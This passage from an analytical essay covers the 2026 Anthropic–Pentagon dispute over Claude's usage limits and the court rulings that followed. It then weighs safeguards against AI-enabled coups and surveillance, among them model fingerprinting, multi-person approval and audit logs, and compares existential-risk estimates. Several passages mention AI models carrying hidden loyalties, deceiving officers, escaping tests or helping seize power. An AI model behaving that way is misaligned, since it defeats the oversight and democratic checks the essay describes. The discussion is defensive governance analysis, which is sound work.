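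Someone could invent a story that ends in catastrophe for any purchase, and the test wouldn't prevent this, so each step needs its own reason. AlgorithmWatch's chain has three links between its four events. If each event had a one-in-five chance of leading to the next, a serious rights violation would have a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of leaving humanity unable to deal with existential threats, and one of those threats would still have to occur. The same calculation applies to a long story about misalignment. The links may also be connected, which would make the whole chain more likely than the multiplication suggests. For example, a government that has escaped the control of its courts will find it easier to escape the control of its voters.

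## What changes when a company refuses a contract

Refusing a contract that would make an existential catastrophe more likely doesn't necessarily make the world safer. The effect of a refusal depends on whether another supplier would step in, how soon, with how good a model and on what terms. It also depends on how the refusal affects later bargaining between companies and governments.

### Estimating the difference

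A rough calculation can combine the answers to the first four questions. Suppose a company's model would add one unit of risk in each of the next five years, or five units in all. If the company refuses the contract, a competitor has a 95% chance of taking over after six months with an equally risky product. The expected risk is then 0.95 × 4.5, or about 4.3 units, so refusing removes only about 15% of the original risk. If the competitor accepts weaker limits and its product is 30% riskier, the expected risk is 0.95 × 4.5 × 1.3, or about 5.6 units, so refusing increases the risk.

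A less capable replacement gives a would-be dictator a weaker tool, but it may also be more likely to misidentify a school as a barracks.

The effect of a refusal on later bargaining is much harder to quantify. One refusal may encourage others, and if every company with a frontier model refused, the government would have no substitute. But a refusal may also lead the government to ensure it never again depends on a company that can refuse.

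Refusing a term is different from refusing a contract. A company that objects to a clause can accept it anyway, walk away, or propose softer wording, and a refusal may look better than one of these options and worse than another. An engineer considering whether to turn down a defence project can ask similar questions about whoever would get the job instead.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it promised not to design AI for weapons.

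Project Maven continued with other suppliers after Google withdrew. The withdrawal may have slowed the programme for a while, but it didn't keep AI out of drone surveillance. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, now helps American forces find and choose targets. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and that July the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies to supply general-purpose models. The withdrawal did show employees elsewhere that a protest could make a large company give up a military contract.

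### Anthropic's two restrictions

The fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

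Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either restriction. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. The military's version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Unless the model refused a request, the restrictions worked only if the Pentagon kept its word.

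In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for everyday work. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

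On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were "understandable", but that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. As Judge Lin later pointed out, these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

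Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Hegseth formally signed the designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

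Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. He may have had the company's standard terms in mind, since the court record shows only the two restrictions still in dispute by February.

### Why two courts disagreed

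Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck it down on August 27 | Upheld it 2-1 on September 25 |
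| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether skipping required steps mattered | Yes, it might have changed the decision | No, the decision would have been the same |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin read it as aimed at secret acts, such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic couldn't, the Pentagon argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Judge Lin found no reason to suspect this, and noted that many other software suppliers could do the same.

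Section 4713 is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the section covers the risk that anyone may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that the section can apply to a supplier with no hostile intent. In its view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing to the model after delivering it.

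The wording explains much of the disagreement, but the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive from the same events. Judge Lin relied on what officials had said at the time, including Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance", and found that they had violated the company's right to free speech. The appeals court's majority saw no connection between the Pentagon's motive and Anthropic's public statements about AI safety.

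The courts also treated the Pentagon's shortcuts differently. Its own rules for section 3252 require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Judge Lin considered such lapses serious. Under section 4713, the appeals court's majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required steps but called the error harmless.

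The appeals judges were also more reluctant to interfere with the military. In April, they refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson, who had joined the April order, dissented in September over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk.

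For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, including the work its contractors do under them. Judge Lin's ruling still blocks the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's attempt to stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their non-Pentagon work.

Neither court said that a supplier can make the government accept its limits. Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead of a rarely used statute.

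On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full appeals court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request.

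The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had not announced a decision.

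The September ruling's reasoning about training may be the part that matters most for existential risk. If the government can exclude a supplier because training makes its model less compliant, companies have a reason to train their models not to refuse orders, including illegal orders whose refusal might hinder a coup. But the dispute was about lawful uses, so a later court might protect a supplier whose model refuses only clearly illegal orders.

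### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Michael estimated that by September 10, about six and a half months after the refusal, the Pentagon had moved roughly 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that the Maven Smart System had switched months earlier, and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

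Michael wrote the risk assessment behind the designation, so he has an interest in calling the switch a success. Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil, which can't run agents or connect to an inbox, so the remark is weak evidence that the new models are worse.

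The military still had access to a frontier model in the meantime. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

The break may still be incomplete. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was still using Claude, he said it wasn't for "war activities", which doesn't rule out other uses. Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding security flaws, seems to be one exception. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying it in April. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026), whose title refers to the commerce secretary, describes the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

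### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal achieved almost nothing on the first three questions. Another supplier stepped in within hours, and the replacement models were probably about as good. The military had no gap in its access to frontier models, so the refusal did not keep frontier AI out of its operations.

It is harder to say whether the new terms are worse. OpenAI's published limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons have more qualifications than Anthropic's. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, whereas OpenAI says it screens requests and has engineers with security clearance involved. OpenAI's limits may therefore protect people better despite being vaguer, but that depends on how much its staff and software can see, which the company has not shown. The terms that Google and xAI accepted for classified networks are still secret.

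Anthropic's refusal also seems to have improved OpenAI's terms. Without the public fight it caused, OpenAI would probably not have added its clause on purchased personal data.

The effect on later bargaining is mixed. Anthropic's supporters who filed briefs in the Washington case included technology trade associations, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price that day. Other large companies may conclude that they could afford to refuse too, but a start-up that depends on defence contracts could not.

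However, the next company to refuse will have less leverage. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and it now uses several. Using several models helps protect the Pentagon against hidden loyalties, but it also lets the Pentagon drop any one supplier with much less disruption than in February.

The refusal probably reduced existential risk slightly, mostly by drawing public attention to what governments want from AI. The dispute also prompted bills in Congress, which could bind every supplier. A final defeat in the Washington case could outweigh these gains if it made companies afraid to set limits or to train their models to refuse.

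### Should suppliers set limits at all?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence contractor Anduril, argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should decide how the military behaves. Even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the supplier has a say in those decisions, it is making government policy.

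Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, accepts that this could be a good reason for the Pentagon to end the contract and buy from someone else. But he thinks Luckey conflates two ideas, because democracy requires elected leaders to make decisions about national security but doesn't require a private company to sell them whatever they want, on their terms, or face destruction.

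He adds that a defence secretary who trusts himself might still welcome limits that would restrain a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to support unrestricted use. But a poll lacks the authority of an election, and people who like these two restrictions might object to a company's next one.

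Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, bases his argument on power instead of democracy. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson reasons that if the comparison is right, an AI company is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government would tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic had to accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

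Wiblin replies that this may be a good prediction of how governments behave, but that predictable behaviour can still be wrong. He also doubts Thompson's explanation, because a government that feared private superweapons would try to control the whole industry rather than punish the company that had done most to warn it.

That reply was stronger when he made it in March than it is now. In June the government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models on security grounds, and in September several leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies, including Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. But the accord is voluntary, and none of this shows that the Pentagon acted out of fear of private power in February.

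The best case against limits set by suppliers is that they give power to people the public can't hold accountable. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can overrule one, but none of them chose Amodei. The two restrictions happen to protect privacy and human control over killing, but another company might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan because the company gets its chips from factories in China. A general could hardly plan around a rule that the company might reinterpret in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, criticises Judge Lin for giving too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

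As AI takes over more of the army's work, a company with a say in how the army uses it gains a share of state power. Anyone who worries that an AI company's leader might seize power should not want that leader to have a veto over military operations. On this view, a company that dislikes the law should lobby Congress to change it, or decline to sell.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of limit. A fixed rule against one use denies the government something it can buy elsewhere, but does not let the company give orders. The ability to change or disable a model during an operation would be much more dangerous, but Anthropic did not have it. However, Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its restrictions. If so, Luckey has a point, because someone at Anthropic would have been deciding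 on particular operations.

The case against company limits also grows stronger as competition weakens. A general who dislikes Anthropic's terms today can use ChatGPT or Grok. If one company were two years ahead of all the others, its terms of service would effectively be national policy. But a president who wanted to escape every check would also gain the most from such a model, so handing it over without limits would be no safer. Limits written by Congress would be more legitimate than a company's and harder for a president to remove, at least while the executive still obeys the law.

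## Safeguards and how far each would reduce the risk

A leader who wants to escape every check will try to remove the safeguards, whoever wrote them. Davidson and colleagues accept this in their report on AI-enabled coups but still expect safeguards to help. Many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and removing a safeguard takes time and can alert people who would resist. The value of each proposed safeguard therefore depends partly on who could remove it and whether anyone would notice.

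### Contract terms

A contract can forbid a use, require the use of the supplier's screening software or let the supplier withdraw. These terms mostly guard against officials who misuse a model, for example to spy on opponents. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought such terms would be hard to remove, because a government can't change them without the supplier's agreement. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic has since shown how much pressure a government can put on a supplier to agree.

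President Trump weakened such terms further on June 5, 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system in government use without federal approval, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring says agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the safeguards around its models, but tightening a safeguard could now count as modifying the system.

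The approval rule would hinder a supplier's chief executive who wanted to turn the army's software against the government. But The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that the rule applies even when the supplier has safety concerns. If a supplier found that its model was deceiving officers, it would have to wait for an official's approval before repairing it. Requiring officials to decide on emergency repairs within a few hours would reduce that danger while still subjecting the company's changes to approval.

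Outsiders may never learn that a contract exists, let alone that it has been breached. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a proposal in this year's defence legislation to require the Pentagon to report "other transactions" publicly, as it does other contracts.

### Several suppliers, and who gets the best models

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. One of them, Oracle, is better known for databases and data centres than for frontier models, so the number of independent models is probably smaller than eight.

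Buying from several suppliers mainly protects against a hidden loyalty in one company's models. But if eight suppliers had equal shares, each would supply 12.5% of military AI systems, more than the 10% that Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup. Officers in charge of the other systems would therefore need standing orders to protect the legislature and the courts.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend using AI from several companies to design military systems, because different contractors may rely on the same model. The Pentagon could abandon this safeguard by letting one supplier win most of the work, which would be visible in its spending. But with more suppliers, there are more places where a spy could steal a model.

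Having several suppliers doesn't help if a few officials get the strongest models before anyone else. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that, under a recent executive order, parts of the US government will get privileged access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month's head start is short today but could be long if AI were rapidly improving itself. Giving congressional staff and independent auditors access on the same day as those officials would remove most of the advantage.

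Current law could miss the most worrying cases. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but this requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A superhuman AI system that advises forty officials on strategy would therefore be exempt.

Sharing everything would create other dangers, because terrorists and foreign governments want these tools too. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and restrict weapons-design tools, with several government bodies overseeing them.

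### AI that follows the law

Developers could train an AI soldier or tax official to refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), warning of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever they serve. Law-following AI would refuse illegal orders even after the army had replaced the human soldiers who would have refused them.

The difficulty is deciding which laws count and whose reading of them to accept. Suppose a president orders military AI systems to surround Congress and attaches an opinion from government lawyers that emergency powers allow it. Systems that accept the government's reading will obey, while systems that rely on their own might resist the coup but might also misread the law and refuse to fight during an invasion.

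Forethought suggests a narrower rule, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. Developers could turn this into a short list of acts, such as blocking a legislature or arresting judges, that a system would refuse to help with unless a court had approved them. On other matters, the system could accept the government's interpretation of the law. The list would clearly cover President Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly, but it might entirely miss a slow executive coup in which each step is arguably legal.

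Some dangerous acts break no law. Davidson and colleagues give the example of inserting a secret loyalty into a model, which would need its own prohibition. A tyrant who controls the legislature can also turn his wishes into law, and law-following AI systems would enforce them more faithfully than human officials ever did.

Anyone able to retrain a model can remove its refusals. To detect such changes, Davidson and colleagues recommend taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if someone alters the model's weights. If a court and a congressional committee each held the fingerprint of the approved version, their inspectors could compare it with that of the version in use. This would reveal tampering but would not rule out a hidden loyalty already present in the approved version, so auditors would also need to examine the training data and code.

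An executive order already requires AI in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A statute could similarly require models to refuse clearly illegal orders. This would also protect suppliers, who might otherwise fear exclusion for training their models to refuse.

### Limits on how much force one person commands

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or several senior officials could have to approve them. The main cost is delay. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of going along with an illegal order, and a 5% chance of being out of reach when a legitimate order is urgent:

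| Who must approve | Illegal order goes through | Urgent legitimate order is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 5% |
| All three officials | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

On these numbers, requiring approval from any two of three officials is safer and faster than relying on one. But the calculation assumes the officials decide independently. If the president picked all three for their loyalty, they may all say yes, so a different body should choose each one.

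These limits are becoming urgent because the Pentagon is centralising its autonomous forces. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The target date is October 1, 2027, and the Senate would have to confirm the commander (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

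*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's plan for a similar command, which would use its machines through the military's other commands. That would leave several commanders in charge of the machines. But an office that can update the software on every machine could take control without giving an order, so updates should also need several people's approval.

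The main existing rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version generally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before development and three to approve it again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this for an "urgent military need". In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) writes that the directive's procedures keep the weapons within geographical limits and let people stop them. These rules are mainly about accidents and do not limit how many weapons one person may command.

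The directive is also easy to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Hegseth to issue an update within 90 days, by September 3, and to review the directive every year. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing or waiving it, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Congress should therefore find out if the Pentagon weakens the rules, but only after it has done so.

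Forethought also suggests geofencing, which would stop a weapon from working in certain places. A geofence around the country's own cities would make the weapon much less useful for a coup. However, the army would want exceptions for machines that defend those cities, and whoever controlled the exceptions could use them to get around the geofence.

### Logs that courts and legislators can read

Forethought wants the government to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records, which officials may not delete at will. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or to a body like the FISA court, the secret court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance in the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to check how AI is used in national security.

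Logs could reveal patterns such as politically biased tax audits. They would also help with loss of control, since investigators could trace what an escaped agent had done. The government can keep its own logs even if the supplier operates under zero data retention.

The Pentagon has already accepted limited auditing of its AI use. Since September 2026, its teams have had to record which models they use to write software, and outside AI services have had to let designated officials audit that use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But these officials would be a poor check on a defense secretary because they work for the Pentagon.

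An agency could hide its worst uses by leaving them out of the log. Auditors could look for gaps by comparing the log with the computing bill. If an agency's computing use doubled while its logged requests stayed level, the auditors should investigate the difference.

The logs could also be dangerous. A complete record of officers' questions would show a suspicious ruler which of them had asked whether an order was legal. Foreign spies would want the record too. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the logs outside the president's control and to require a stated reason for each search.

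### Whistleblowers

Employees who see a hidden programme can report it, but reports about secret work usually reach Congress through the executive branch. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. Forethought therefore wants to let national security staff talk to Congress more freely. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would protect whistleblowers as part of a wider set of limits on military AI, according to Gizmodo.

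Reporting by staff becomes a weaker safeguard as AI replaces them, because fewer people are left who might report a problem. Its failure is also hard to detect, since a year without complaints could mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to complain.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of the reporting by alerting independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. But it seems unwise to teach a model to act against its users whenever it decides they are doing something wrong, given how much harm agents have done by breaking out of their tests. It would be safer to give the model a fixed channel for sending reports to one inspector outside the agency, and no other way to contact anyone.

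### Limits on surveillance and bought data

NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", as quoted by Mondaq. This adds little protection against legal surveillance, which includes most purchases of personal data from brokers. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and Forethought still lists closing this loophole as unfinished work. Existing law does require intelligence agencies to track whether their AI systems are lawful, according to Lawfare.

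A statute would apply to every agency and supplier, unlike the clause in OpenAI's agreement. It would work best if it also required agencies to delete old data so that a future autocrat couldn't use it. However, Congress could repeal the statute or a president could ignore it. Payments to data brokers would be one sign of a breach, unless the agency hid them in a secret budget.

The limits should still leave room for screening DNA orders, the kind of monitoring that Bostrom's argument supports best.

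### The defence bill after the midterms

Most of these proposals need legislation, most likely through the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress passes that defence bill every year. The advocacy group ARI (2026) told the committees drafting the 2027 bill that federal law does not clearly prevent AI weapons from killing people without real human control.

Liang describes the Senate committee's text as much more detailed than the House's. The Senate text would put the directive's review process into law. People would have to be able to supervise each weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The military would collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, although it could still help choose nuclear targets. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than what some Democrats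 had proposed.

The House version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to identify the people responsible for each use of force. It also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

None of the provisions that Liang and Basumallik and colleagues describe would limit how much autonomous force one person can command. The Senate text would require weapons to comply with international law and Pentagon policy, which comes close to requiring law-following AI. But that requirement concerns how the military fights, while a coup would mostly violate constitutional law.

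The House passed its bill on July 22, but the Senate had not voted on its own by mid-November. Banner and Backbone quotes an analyst who expects the final bill to be delayed until early 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so lawmakers may have to start again.

Democrats will then control both chambers. They can write stronger limits, but the president can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Oversight is easier, because committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. A former congressional investigator expects them to look into AI and drone policy. Oversight could expose weak safeguards fairly quickly, but unlike a law, it would depend on who wins the next election.

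### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to the police, so a company that sells the same system to an army and a police force must meet the Act's rules for police use. The Act could therefore restrict a tool for tracking people in the street but not military AI systems that could provide the obedient army a coup would need.

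Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The main talks work by consensus, which lets a single country block a treaty. The secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026, but governments had not agreed on one when that year began.

Compliance is also hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier arms treaty used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No such instrument exists for AI. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step.

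### The price of going slower

Critics of safeguards fear that a careful democracy will lose to a reckless rival. In his January 2026 memo on AI, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Forethought also takes this worry seriously. It prefers safeguards that barely slow adoption, because protecting democracy is of little use if the country loses to a foreign power.

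The safeguards differ in how much they would slow the military. Logs, fingerprints and limits on bought data add almost no delay in battle, so fear of China is a poor reason to oppose them. Approval by several people and long testing can cause delays that matter, though the army also loses if its weapons fail. In the same budget request that seeks billions for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon proposed a two-thirds cut to the office that tests weapons in realistic conditions, according to Liang.

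A remote off switch that only the supplier can operate gives a company some control over the state. Logs that a court can read give it almost none, which is a reason to prefer them.

The ratings below are rough judgements for a country whose courts and legislature still work. If those institutions have lost their independence, nearly every rating falls to "little".

| Safeguard | Coup | Permanent surveillance state | Catastrophic war | Loss of control | Danger it could worsen |
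|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Some | Some | Little | Some, if the supplier can make repairs | A coup by the supplier's leader, if he can change models alone |
| Several suppliers | Much against hidden loyalties, little against a president | Little | Little | Some, since one flaw affects fewer systems | Theft of models |
| Wider access to the best models | Much | Some | Little | Little | Misuse by terrorists or hostile states |
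| Law-following AI | Much, if courts interpret the law | Some | Some | Some, if the training works | A tyranny that writes its own laws |
| Limits on command | Much | Little | Some, by slowing escalation | Some | Defeat, if approval comes too late |
| Logs for courts and legislators | Some | Some | Little | Much for tracing failures | Surveillance of officials, if the ruler gets the logs |
| Whistleblower protection | Some, but less as AI replaces staff | Some | Little | Some | Loss of control, if AI learns to act against its users |
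| Limits on surveillance and bought data | Some | Much, if passed early | Little | Little | Terrorism with mass-casualty weapons, if the limits have no exceptions |

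## Estimating the risk and ranking it among long-run priorities

Anyone choosing between these safeguards and other work needs a rough idea of how large the risk is, because halving a tiny risk can do less good than reducing a large one by a hundredth. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that insiders call their best guesses "p(doom)". A guess is still useful if it comes with a definition and a time period, because readers can then see what they would have to believe to agree with it.

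### What the published numbers refer to

Some of the best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Ord put the chance of one from misaligned AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty and from nuclear war at about one in a thousand. He warned that the true figures could easily be three times higher or lower. The figure for nuclear war is low because he counted only wars from which humanity would never recover. His table has no separate line for a permanent dictatorship, so any risk from AI-enabled coups would fall under his broad categories for other and unforeseen human-made risks.

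In an older survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher appeared to put the chance that human-level AI would cause extinction at 5% to 10%.

Neither source estimates how much of the danger comes from war or deliberate misuse. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) put that question to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the one that had happened. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. The other two were "war", meaning a war between humans that would not have been an existential catastrophe without developments in AI, and "misuse", meaning deliberate misuse outside such a war. The median estimates for these five scenarios were between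 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

The 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup comes from a 2025 interview with Tom Davidson, rebroadcast in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Asked about the next 30 years, Davidson replied, "I would guess it's 10% or something." He added that his guess would be around 2% ignoring AI, and that he was thinking about the United States. The podcast's introduction repeats both numbers but omits the country, so a listener could mistake them for worldwide estimates.

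| Source | Event | Place and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | World, 100 years from 2020 | 10% |
| AI Impacts | Extinction from human-level AI | World, no fixed period | 5–10% (median) |
| Clarke and colleagues | War was the cause, if AI has led to an existential catastrophe | World, no fixed period | 10–12.5% (median) |
| Clarke and colleagues | Misuse was the cause, if AI has led to an existential catastrophe | World, no fixed period | 10–12.5% (median) |
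| Davidson | AI-enabled coup, whether or not it lasts | United States, 30 years | About 10% |

### Why nobody should add them up

The survey's figures are shares of a total risk that respondents weren't asked to estimate, so its figure of about 10% for war can't be added to Ord's 10% for misaligned AI and Davidson's 10% for a coup. A researcher who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that war would be the cause in 12.5% of those cases, should put the risk from war at 2.5%.

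Davidson's estimate includes coups that would never become existential, and it covers a shorter period than Ord's. If the same risk continued for a century, the chance of at least one coup would be about 30% (1 − 0.9^(100/30)), but Davidson expects the risk to peak while governments are handing work over to AI. If the AI systems that end up running the state protect the balance of power, a coup could become almost impossible without most people's support.

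The events also overlap. A misaligned AI might persuade an ambitious president to attempt a coup and then take control itself. Both Ord and Davidson could count that case, so adding their figures would count it twice.

The survey's six options were supposed to cover every possibility, but their median probabilities add up to at most 82.5% rather than 100%. The respondents disagreed so much that the medians show little of what they thought. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. The respondents' median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

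The survey's definition was also a problem because it counted any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. A reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had one been built. Clarke and his co-authors agreed that they should have made this clearer, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

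The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined probability of 50%. Even in 2020, many people who worked on AI risk for a living thought that a large part of it came from something other than AI systems seizing control.

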